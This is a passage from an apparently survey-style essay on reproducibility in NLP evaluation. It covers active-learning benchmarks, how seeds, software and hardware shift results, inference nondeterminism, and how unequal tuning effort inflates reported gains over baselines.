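Papers on active learning usually propose a new acquisition function. Ghose and Nguyen asked whether that choice matters more than the prediction pipeline (the classifier and its text representation). They tested every combination of five datasets, seven pipelines, five acquisition strategies including random sampling, and two batch sizes. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,050 runs, and continued each run until 5,000 texts were labelled.

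Six of the pipelines paired a support vector machine or a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with one of three frozen representations. These were averaged word vectors and the embeddings from two pretrained models, Universal Sentence Encoder and MPNet. The seventh was RoBERTa, a transformer that they fine-tuned. They measured the gain as a percentage of the random-sampling score:

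100 · (F1 with active learning − F1 with random sampling) / F1 with random sampling.

| Classifier | Representation | Active learning did worse than random sampling | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Averaged word vectors | 61.7% | −1.90% |
| Support vector machine | Universal Sentence Encoder | 61.6% | −0.64% |
| Support vector machine | MPNet | 63.7% | −1.48% |
| Random forest | Averaged word vectors | 47.3% | −0.30% |
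| Random forest | Universal Sentence Encoder | 60.6% | −0.63% |
| Random forest | MPNet | 60.1% | −1.24% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Its own | 7.7% | +1.01% |

Active learning lost 52% of all comparisons, and 59% when RoBERTa is excluded. The effect of the representation also depended on the classifier. Of the three representations, averaged word vectors gave the lowest average gain with the support vector machine and the highest with the random forest.

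Ghose and Nguyen fitted a model to predict the gain from the experimental settings. The pipeline had an importance of 0.63, compared with 0.42 for the acquisition function and 0.41 for the combination of the two. RoBERTa probably accounts for part of the pipeline's lead, because its results differ so much from the rest. It isn't clear whether RoBERTa did better because of its pretraining or because fine-tuning adapted its representation to the task.

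The acquisition functions also differed in how often they did worse than random sampling. Margin sampling did worse in 38% of comparisons and discriminative active learning in 70%, although the latter was the best strategy in Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech task with an unbiased start. The rarity of the target class can't fully explain the reversal, because discriminative active learning was also among the weaker strategies on AG News, where the target was about as rare.

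MPNet ranked about 100 places above Universal Sentence Encoder on the MTEB leaderboard, but active learning's gain over random sampling was smaller with MPNet. This is compatible with Rauch and colleagues' finding that models near the top of the leaderboard generally gave higher accuracy, because a better embedding can also raise the random-sampling score, which may leave less for active learning to add.

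### How chance changes the ranking

Some differences between studies may be due to chance. Ji, Kaestner and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness is the Root of All Evil*, measured how much the starting examples and starting weights affected comparisons of active-learning strategies on images, not text. They trained models with every combination of several sets of starting examples and several sets of starting weights, so they could vary one while averaging over the other.

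A strategy's penalty is the share of rounds in which another strategy did significantly better, averaged over all its pairings, so lower is better. Entropy sampling had a lower penalty than BADGE with one set of starting weights (0.01 versus 0.04) but a higher one with another (0.06 versus 0.02). Changing the starting examples also reversed the order of some strategies with similar scores.

These penalties are close to what chance would produce. Ji and colleagues used three trials per test and a 90% confidence level. If two strategies were equally good, each would appear significantly worse than the other in about 5% of rounds. The reversal between entropy and BADGE is therefore better evidence that the experiment couldn't distinguish the two strategies than that each works better with different starting weights.

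Other changes had larger effects. Switching from one model of graphics processor to another raised BADGE's penalty from 0.08 to 0.26, even with the same seeds and calculations set to give repeatable results. This moved BADGE from ranking just ahead of BALD to clearly behind it.

Reported results for the random-sampling baseline also differ by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, according to a 2021 survey by Ren and colleagues cited in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026). Most of the average gains in Ghose and Nguyen's experiments were around 1%, positive or negative, so using a baseline copied from another paper could easily hide a real gain or produce a false one.

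### A grid of 4.6 million combinations

To find out why studies of active learning contradict one another, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, varied six settings at once:

92 datasets × 5 train–test splits × 20 starting sets × 28 strategy implementations × 6 batch sizes × 3 classifiers = 4,636,800 combinations.

The experiments took about 3.6 million processor hours and used general classification datasets from public collections. The classifiers were a small neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest. As in Rauch and colleagues' set-up, simple classifiers learn from fixed lists of numbers, but the experiments don't test language-model embeddings directly.

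The choice of dataset had a very large effect, with correlations between results on different datasets as low as 30%. The rankings of the strategies differed greatly between small and very large batches but little between batches of similar size, which may be why Ghose and Nguyen found no overall effect when they compared batches of 200 and 500. The ranking also depended on the classifier and differed most between the random forest and the support vector machine.

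How a study summarised each run also mattered. A strategy that learns quickly and then levels off looks better when a study averages the score over all rounds than when it reports only the final score. Gonsior and colleagues recommended the average because it agreed best with the other summaries.

By contrast, the starting set and the train–test split hardly changed the overall ranking. This doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues, because Gonsior and colleagues averaged over many datasets and settings. That evens out the effect of any one starting set, which a study with two datasets can't do.

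The choice of software strongly influenced results. Two implementations of QUIRE, a strategy that looks for examples that are both informative and typical, produced results with a correlation of only 44.5%. Even for random sampling, the correlation between two implementations was only 78.5%. In the scikit-activeml package, the entropy, margin and least-confidence rules behaved more like one another than like the same rules in other packages. Rauch and colleagues built their benchmark on scikit-activeml, so its implementations may have influenced their ranking of margin and entropy.

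To find out how much of the grid they needed to get the same ranking of strategies, Gonsior and colleagues then compared the rankings from random subsets of different sizes with the full ranking. Below about 2,000 combinations, the agreement varied widely. From about 4,000 upwards, the correlation was almost always between 80% and 100%. Running 4,000 combinations, less than 0.1% of the grid, would take about 3,100 processor hours at the average time per combination. They estimated that seven of the 17 earlier studies they reviewed had fewer than 4,000 combinations.

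The subsets have to be varied as well as large. When Gonsior and colleagues fixed the batch size or the classifier, the correlation with the full ranking never reached 95%, however many combinations they drew. This fits poorly with their advice that researchers can safely use a single classifier. The threshold of 4,000 combinations applies to their grid, and a study of text embeddings might need more or fewer.

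### Strategies that hold up

The best strategy varies, but some do well across many settings. In Rauch and colleagues' experiments, margin, entropy and BADGE were the top three strategies whether the first batch was chosen at random or by TypiClust. Margin-based rules also ranked first in Gonsior and colleagues' experiments and were the only ones to beat random sampling overall. That ranking counted missing results as zero, which penalised slow or faulty software, but margin sampling also did best in Ghose and Nguyen's study.

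*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tested active learning on raw language-model embeddings and on features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each embedding with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On both representations, uncertainty rules reached higher accuracy with fewer labels than random sampling or rules that select varied examples. The comparison covered only one category of text.

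A team that can't test several strategies therefore has good reason to choose margin sampling over CoreSet, but less reason to expect a large benefit over random sampling. In Ghose and Nguyen's study, margin sampling still had an average gain of −0.25% across all pipelines, and Gonsior and colleagues found that strategies differed by less than 1% on most datasets. Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech results also suggest caution with uncertainty rules when the target class is rare and hard to recognise.

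People who use active learning mostly choose these simple rules. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work with language data and collected details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. Uncertainty sampling was by far the most common strategy. Most of the projects used language models, typically small ones such as BERT, and only two used models with a billion parameters or more.

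Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful and said that active learning had been effective in 67%. Of the 33 respondents, 28 would use it again. These answers don't measure a gain over random sampling, since a project can succeed without active learning having saved any labels. The sample may also favour active learning, because Romberg and colleagues personally invited about 600 people who had published on the subject. Even so, choosing a suitable model and acquisition function was among the three main obstacles users reported.

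## Random seeds, software and hardware

Ji and colleagues' ranking of active-learning strategies changed when they switched to another graphics processor, even though they kept the same seeds. Other neural networks are also sensitive to such changes. In *Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research*, Crane (2018) trained one question-answering model hundreds of times, changing only the seed, the software or the hardware. The gap between the best and worst scores was larger than most of the gains reported for the task. This comparison exaggerates the role of chance, because the gap grows with the number of runs, but chance could still explain most of those gains under a fairer comparison.

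### How two runs drift apart

The random seed fixes a network's starting weights, the order of its training examples, its dropout and, in some models, the vectors for unknown words. A program that uses the same seed and random-number generator will repeat these random choices exactly.

The seed does not control rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

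(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

The first order loses each 0.4 to rounding, while the second adds them together before adding the large number. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so real errors are far smaller, but a neural network computes a huge number of sums. To save time, a processor splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part and combines the results. A different chip, mathematics library or number of threads (strands of computation that run side by side) can split the sum differently.

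These tiny differences can grow during training. If two runs have slightly different weights after one step, their next updates also differ slightly. Many different sets of weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and Crane argues that a minor change in the arithmetic can be enough to change which one a run reaches.

### One model in different environments

Crane's task was answer selection, in which a model ranks candidate sentences by how likely they are to answer a question. The main measure was average precision. For each correct sentence, one computes the share of sentences ranked at or above it that are correct, and the average of these shares is the question's score. If the correct sentences come first and third, for example, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. The reported figure is the average score over all test questions, 100 in the TrecQA dataset and 243 in WikiQA.

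The model was a simplified version of a 2015 design by Aliaksei Severyn and Alessandro Moschitti. One small convolutional network processes the question, another processes the candidate sentence, and a final part combines their outputs. Crane's reference run used PyTorch 0.1.12, one thread on an Intel processor, Intel's mathematics library and the seed 1234. Each row after the first changes one part of that set-up.

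| Set-up | Average precision, TrecQA | Average precision, WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 0.7495 | 0.6732 |
| PyTorch 0.2.0 | 0.7234 | 0.6773 |
| AMD processor | 0.7487 | 0.6772 |
| OpenBLAS mathematics library | 0.7307 | 0.6773 |
| Two to six threads | 0.7477 to 0.7495 | 0.6732 to 0.6802 |
| GeForce graphics processor, default library | 0.7277 | 0.6604 |
| GeForce graphics processor, default library off | 0.7474 | 0.6873 |
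| Tesla graphics processor | 0.7527 | 0.6852 |

The newer version of PyTorch, 0.2.0, lowered the TrecQA score by 0.026 and slightly raised the WikiQA score. The TrecQA drop was the only difference in the table that Crane found statistically significant, and Crane did not correct for the number of comparisons. Each version had only one run, so the test compared two trained models across the test questions and can't establish that version 0.2.0 generally does worse.

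Crane also ran successive versions of the model's code from its public repository, and average precision ranged from 0.671 to 0.759 on TrecQA and from 0.537 to 0.686 on WikiQA. Part of this variation may have other causes, since several versions would not run in the standard environment and some gave different results on each run. But if a paper links to its code without naming the version, readers can't tell which of these scores to expect.

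Rounding for publication can also inflate a difference. One default installation gave either 0.7485 or 0.7487 on TrecQA, a difference of 0.0002. Crane points out that two scores equally close, 0.7484 and 0.7486, become 0.748 and 0.749 when a paper reports three decimals, so the difference looks five times as large.

### Two hundred seeds

Crane then trained the model with the same 200 seeds on the Intel processor and on the GeForce graphics processor. On TrecQA, the gap between the highest and lowest average precision was 0.0393 on the Intel processor and 0.0379 on the graphics processor. On WikiQA, the gaps were 0.0705 and 0.0712. The model beat systems that came out later when it had a lucky seed, but with an unlucky one it scored slightly below earlier published work and might never have been published.

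A seed that did well on one processor often did not on the other. The rank correlation between scores on the two processors was only 0.41 on TrecQA and 0.46 on WikiQA, so changing the hardware could turn an average run into one of the best or worst. But over all 200 seeds, Crane found no significant difference between the processors. A researcher who compared them using one seed could easily have concluded that one was better for this model.

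### Comparing the spread with published gains

Crane described the WikiQA ranges as an order of magnitude larger than a typical published improvement. But the range between the best and worst run grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations for two runs, 3.1 for ten and 5.5 for 200. Ten seeds would therefore have given a TrecQA range of about 0.022 instead of 0.039 for the same model.

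A published gain is usually the difference between one run of a new model and one run of an old one. To judge it, we need to know how much two single runs differ by chance, which we can estimate roughly from Crane's ranges. Dividing the range by 5.5 gives the standard deviation σ of a single run, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 · σ.

| | TrecQA | WikiQA |
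|---|---|---|
| Range over 200 seeds, Intel processor | 0.039 | 0.071 |
| Estimated standard deviation of one run | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Estimated standard deviation of the difference between two runs | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Median size of a published step | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The last row comes from Crane's lists of successive published results. For TrecQA, it covers the ten steps from 2013 to 2017 on the original version of the dataset and leaves out older systems that a simple word-overlap score could beat. These steps changed average precision by 0.002 to 0.033, and six of them changed it by 0.004 or less. Two runs of the same model would differ by more than 0.004 about two-thirds of the time. On WikiQA, chance differences are roughly twice the median step.

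These estimates assume that scores are roughly normal and that the other published models vary about as much as this one. If so, most individual gains are too small to establish that one model is better than the one before it. The largest gain, 0.033 for Severyn and Moschitti's model, is hard to attribute to seeds, and seeds cannot explain the total rise on TrecQA from 0.709 to 0.782 over those years.

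The same measure can be applied to changes of software and hardware. If a new version of PyTorch changed only the rounding, running it would be like using a new random seed, and a difference of 0.026 on TrecQA would occur about 1% of the time. That is rare, but Crane tried around ten changes and compared them all with the same reference run. Most lowered the score on TrecQA and most raised it on WikiQA, as one would expect if the reference run was somewhat lucky on TrecQA and unlucky on WikiQA. Distinguishing a real effect of the software from luck in the reference run would require several seeds per version.

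Crane used enough seeds to compare the two processors. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation, the average difference between them on TrecQA has a standard error of about 0.0005. Crane would almost certainly have detected a true difference of 0.002, so finding no significant difference is good evidence that the processors are equivalent for this model.

### Two name taggers change places

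A year earlier, *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) had examined two systems for finding names in text. Xuezhe Ma and Eduard Hovy had reported an F1 score of 91.21 for their system and concluded that it was significantly better than one by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, which scored 90.94. Reimers and Gurevych ran both systems many times, changing only the seed.

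| System | Published F1 | Seeds | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The median scores put the two systems in the opposite order from the published scores. With this many runs, the 0.17-point difference is much larger than chance would explain. A comparison of single runs would often miss it, because if the scores are roughly normal, one run of Ma and Hovy's system beats one run of the other about 28% of the time. Their published score was also higher than any of the 86 repeats, so something besides the seed may have differed, such as the software or the settings.

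The systems' designs differed mainly in how they built vectors from a word's letters. When Reimers and Gurevych compared the two methods in one network with everything else equal, they found no significant difference on names. The small advantage of Lample and colleagues' system therefore probably came from other parts of the programs.

Choosing the run with the best score on development data, a separate set of labelled examples, did not reliably identify the best run on test data. For Lample and colleagues' system, the rank correlation between development and test scores was only 0.23. The run with the best development score got 90.31 on the test data, while the run with the second-best development score got 91.00. Reimers and Gurevych also rejected fixing one seed for everybody, because although this would make a result repeatable, nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

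They then drew 1,830 random configurations of a similar network for five tasks and trained each with two seeds. For names, the two runs typically differed by 0.38 points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08. The largest difference was in a task that covers all mentions of an entity, including phrases such as *U.S. president*. One seed gave 82.5 and the other 74.3. Results probably vary more between seeds for random configurations than for a carefully tuned system. The standard deviations in the table imply that two runs of either published tagger would typically differ by only about 0.2 points.

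### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

Pretrained transformers start fine-tuning with nearly all their weights already in place. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) tested how much chance still affects the results, using the large version of BERT. Only its output layer, with 0.0006% of the weights, started from random values. They varied those values and the order of the training data.

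The experiments used one seed for the starting weights and another for the data order. They covered every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders on three tasks, and every combination of 15 of each on a fourth. The table shows the standard deviation of validation scores, in points, first over all runs and then with one of the two seeds held fixed.

| Task | Training examples | All runs | Same starting weights | Same data order |
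|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that starting weights and data order contribute about equally to the variance in results. The table also suggests that neither contributes much alone. On the paraphrase and inference tasks, fixing either seed removes at most about a tenth of the variance, so most of it depends on the particular combination of weights and order.

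The standard deviations on the three smaller datasets are large partly because some runs failed during training and ended up little better than always guessing the most common label. The scores on paraphrases and inference therefore form two clusters, and a researcher with a single run is more likely to see a normal score or a complete failure than something in between.

Dodge and colleagues also reported that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds on each task differed significantly. Part of this difference arises because the seeds were selected after their scores were known. Even if 25 seeds were equally good, comparing the best with the worst in this way would give a p-value of around 0.01, and several of the reported values are close to that. The results for one set of starting weights, number 12, are more convincing, because it came first on two tasks, second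 on another and third on the last.

The best runs scored far above earlier results for the same model. On inference, the best run reached 77.3%, compared with 70.0% and 70.4% in two earlier papers. On paraphrases, the best run scored 91.4, higher than three newer models, including RoBERTa at 90.9. The newer models might well have improved with hundreds of attempts too, as Dodge and colleagues expected. These scores also come from the same data used to select the best runs. The inference task has only 277 validation examples, so each is worth 0.36 points, and the best of 625 runs probably owes some of its lead to luck with those examples.

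### Language models trained more than once

Most evidence on seeds comes from small models because repeating the pretraining of a large language model is so expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the original one at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. This gave ten seeds per size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed set the starting weights and how the program shuffled the text and packed it into batches.

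Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the training error suddenly jumped and accuracy dropped. Measurements of both runs' weights had begun to deviate long before their scores got worse. A team that trained only one model of this size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting one of these runs, and no other run to compare it with.

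Similar accuracy did not mean similar answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It settled at about 0.5. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25% and a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. A claim about overall accuracy may therefore survive a change of seed when a claim about particular answers does not.

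Other researchers can use the repeated runs to test their own findings. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that mention one person once and another twice. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands somebody a drink, so the missing name should be *Mary*. Early in training, the models tended to choose *John*, and accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The dip is clearly not a quirk of one seed, because it occurred in all nine additional runs they checked at 160 million parameters, with an average low point of 27.7%.

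Scores of fine-tuned models can vary widely between random seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and recipes before they repeated one configuration with new seeds. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than almost all the effects they had been interpreting. The repeats invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

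They compared this spread with sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on one particular set of questions. They estimated sampling error at ±3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and described the variation from training as roughly twice as large. That ratio is very uncertain because there were so few runs. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7.

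The low score also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs. In that run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. Other properties hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos could distinguish one difference in accuracy from chance. Adding a second phase of training changed the score by 6.9 points, which is less than the gap between the best and worst of the three seeds. They could detect this change because they estimated it from 15 separately trained models. An effect smaller than the range of single runs can be real, but detecting it takes more than two runs.

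A gain can also be very steady across seeds. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets improves a language model's later training on text. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without the warm-up, using three seeds for each.

| Seed | Average over ten benchmarks without warm-up | Gain from warm-up | Gain on a grammar benchmark |
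|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 54.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 54.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

The average gain barely changed, but the effect on grammar changed sign. The average gain was probably steadier partly because each figure averages ten benchmarks and several points in the second half of training. The choice of when to measure can change a result, much as the choice of seed can. In a single measurement at the end of training, the warm-up appeared to raise one smaller model's grammar score by 2.9 points, but the average effect over the second half of the same run was −0.3.

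Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only this configuration, which had the largest gain at that size. The same kind of model trained on another mixture of text showed a gain of 0.0, measured with one seed. A gain that is stable across seeds is not due to a lucky draw of starting weights and data order, but its size can still depend on the training data.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Scores can vary even when nobody retrains the model. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the program should always take the most probable token and so give the same answer each time.

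A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, partly because of rounding. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the problem to rounding combined with dynamic batching, in which a server processes requests from different users together in groups. The size of the group depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits its sums differently for different sizes, which slightly changes the probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick the other one, and every later token then builds on a different text.

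According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the random timing of parallel calculations only partly explains why a language model can answer the same question differently. The paper credits Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with showing in 2025 that the individual calculations often repeat exactly when the number of requests processed together stays the same. That number varies with the other requests that arrive at the same time, which the user can't control. Setting a seed doesn't help, because it only fixes the random choice of tokens.

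The number format affects the size of these shifts. Many language models use 16-bit numbers to save memory. Two common formats are BF16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits, and FP16, which keeps 11, so rounding in BF16 is eight times as coarse. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the top token's probability for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On mathematics and programming problems, it was between about 0.002 and 0.006 with BF16, and roughly 5 to 11 times smaller with FP16.

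Such small shifts matter mainly when the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities explains why. If a token's score changes by a small amount *d*, its probability *p* changes by about

p(1 − p) · d.

This is 0.25*d* at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01*d* at 0.99. A long answer contains many tokens, so even a model that is usually confident may have two nearly tied candidates for at least one of them.

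The variation was similar across models, and *Beyond Reproducibility* concludes that it is unlikely to explain why one model outscores another on a benchmark. That is reasonable for large benchmarks, where changed answers mostly cancel out, but on a small one a few changed answers can reorder models with similar scores. The 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a popular benchmark, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

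Developers can remove this source of variation with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), such systems have produced bit-for-bit identical outputs across repeated runs and changing groups, though with some drawbacks. Researchers who rent a model over the internet usually can't choose how the server does its calculations. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models can also change while their version names stay the same, so researchers may not be testing the same model each time.

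## Tuning effort, weak baselines and the choice of starting model

Because scores vary from run to run, a method that gets more attempts will usually have a higher best score, even if it is no better than its rival. Researchers tend to give their own method more attempts than the baseline, trying different learning rates, network sizes and seeds until it works well. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned an older type of language model and found that it beat two newer designs that had outscored it in earlier papers. In current research, gains also depend on the pretrained model that training starts from, and the same training method can add more than 20 points to one model's score and almost nothing to another's.

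### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the runs of each vary normally around the same average with a standard deviation of one point. The best of several runs then lies above the average by the following amounts:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in points above the average | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

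If two methods are equally good, a team that reports the best of ten runs for the new one and a single run of the old one will find an average gain of 1.54 points. The new method will also score higher ten times in eleven, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the highest and ten of them use the new method.

The team gains the full 1.54 points only if it picks its best run by test score. If it picks by validation score and reports the test score, the expected advantage is multiplied by the correlation between the two scores, assuming both are roughly normal. In Reimers and Gurevych's repeated runs of one name tagger, that correlation was only 0.23, which would leave about 0.35 points.

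When the attempts differ in their settings as well as their seeds, part of the improvement is real and will appear again in new runs. But that part comes from the settings, and the old method might have improved just as much from the same search. This confounds the comparison, just as giving the two models different word vectors would.

### The expected best score for a given budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to show how a comparison depends on tuning. A team trains a model several times with randomly chosen settings and records each validation score. It then estimates the best score that someone could expect from *n* such trials:

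E[best of n] = Σ_v v · ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ).

Here P(V ≤ v) is the share of recorded scores that are no higher than *v*. It is raised to the power *n* because the best of *n* trials is no higher than *v* only if all *n* scores are. Subtracting the second term leaves the chance that the best score is exactly *v*.

Suppose four trials of an old method score 74, 75, 76 and 77, and four trials of a new one score 66, 72, 76 and 82. With *n* = 2, the new method's best score is 82 with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, 76 with probability 5/16, 72 with probability 3/16 and 66 with probability 1/16, so its expected best score is 77.25.

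| Trials | Old method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 74.0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 77.3 | +1.1 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 79.8 | +3.2 |

The new method is worse than the old one when each gets one trial, but better when each gets two. Comparing four trials of the new method with one of the old would give an expected gain of 4.3 points, larger than the gain in any row of the table.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula tends to give values that are too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The formula is biased because it can count the same recorded trial twice. Averaging over all six pairs of different trials instead raises the new method's expected best of two from 77.3 to 78.3. The bias is largest when *n* is close to the number of recorded trials, so it is safest to run many more trials than the largest budget of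 interest.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues applied their method to a five-way sentiment task, running 50 trials each of a convolutional network and of logistic regression on word counts. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network did better beyond that. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. A trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so an equal number of trials gave the network about 25 times as much computing time.

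The best choice of word vectors also depended on the computing budget. On a two-way version of the task, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues compared GloVe vectors alone with GloVe plus ELMo, a pretrained network whose word vectors change with the sentence. GloVe alone had the highest expected accuracy with less than two hours of computing, adding frozen ELMo vectors was best from about six hours to a day, and fine-tuning ELMo was best with ten days. An earlier paper had concluded that freezing ELMo was better than fine-tuning it, but this held only for the middle range of budgets.

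Readers usually can't work out how much tuning a published score required. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues found that a well-known question-answering model needed 55 tuning trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, before it could be expected to match the score in its original paper. For four models in another paper, the number of trials needed ranged from 2 for the simplest baseline to 20 for the paper's own model. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference, only 10% reported the number of trials.

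### Older models that caught up

Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS. The recurrent highway network applies several processing steps to each word, while NAS is a network that an automated search selected from thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner adjusted six or seven settings for each design, including the learning rate and several kinds of dropout, and needed about 1,500 trials for a typical model.

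The first column of scores below comes from the original papers, and the other two come from the retuned models with 24 million parameters. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Model | Published, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

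The published models all had between 24 and 28 million parameters. On Penn Treebank, the LSTM went from 5.0 points behind NAS to 1.4 points ahead. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds and concluded that a difference of 1.0 points was robust, so the LSTM's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tuning favoured lucky runs only slightly. The selected validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the repeats. If all 1,500 trials had differed only by chance, the best would have been more than three standard deviations better than average.

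Tuning on the right dataset affected the score slightly more than the choice of design did. Earlier papers had typically chosen settings on Penn Treebank and reused them on Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did this with a one-layer LSTM, it scored 76.3. Tuning on Wikitext-2 itself lowered the score to 65.9, an improvement of 10.4 points, while the best and worst of the three designs differed by 9.7.

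Some of the LSTM's improvement came from features that Melis and colleagues added, such as connections that skip layers, rather than from tuning. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the original researchers had tuned the newer designs more thoroughly. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) provides independent support, reporting that a standard LSTM with different training methods reached 57.3 on Penn Treebank with 24 million parameters. On the third dataset Melis and colleagues used, where a model predicts single characters, the retuned LSTM and highway network tied. Both did slightly worse than the best published highway network, which had trained about ten times as long.

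Document classification had a similar history. In *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification*, Adhikari, Ram and colleagues (2019) tested a single-layer LSTM that reads each document in both directions. They regularised it with techniques such as dropout, which limit overfitting. Its main competitor was the hierarchical attention network, which builds a vector for each sentence and then combines those vectors. All the neural models they trained from scratch started from the Google News word2vec vectors.

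The table shows test scores, averaged over five seeds for the models that Adhikari and colleagues ran themselves. The first two columns are F1 and the others are accuracy.

| Model | Reuters news | Paper abstracts | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word counts | 86.1 | 69.1 | 42.4 | 59.6 |
| Hierarchical attention network, rerun | 85.2 | 68.0 | 51.2 | 67.9 |
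| Hierarchical attention network, published | – | – | 49.4 | 70.5 |
| LSTM without the extra regularisation | 84.9 | 69.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 |
| LSTM with regularisation | 87.0 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 68.7 |

The regularised LSTM beat the rerun attention network on all four datasets. Against the published scores, it was 3.4 points ahead on IMDB and 1.8 points behind on Yelp. The original paper's training and test splits were not available for either dataset, so those differences reflect the data split as well as the model.

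Adhikari and colleagues tuned the baselines but gave the extra regularisation only to their own LSTM, so their comparison still has some of the inequality they set out to correct. The attention network might also have improved with it. But even without it, the LSTM beat the attention network on three of the four datasets, which is better evidence that the more complex design brought no benefit here.

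The best published score on the paper abstracts was 71.0, from a model called SGM, half a point above the regularised LSTM. However, SGM's score is a maximum, while the LSTM's 70.5 is an average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of five such LSTM runs should score about 71.1, so reporting a maximum could account for all of SGM's lead.

### A baseline that learns nothing

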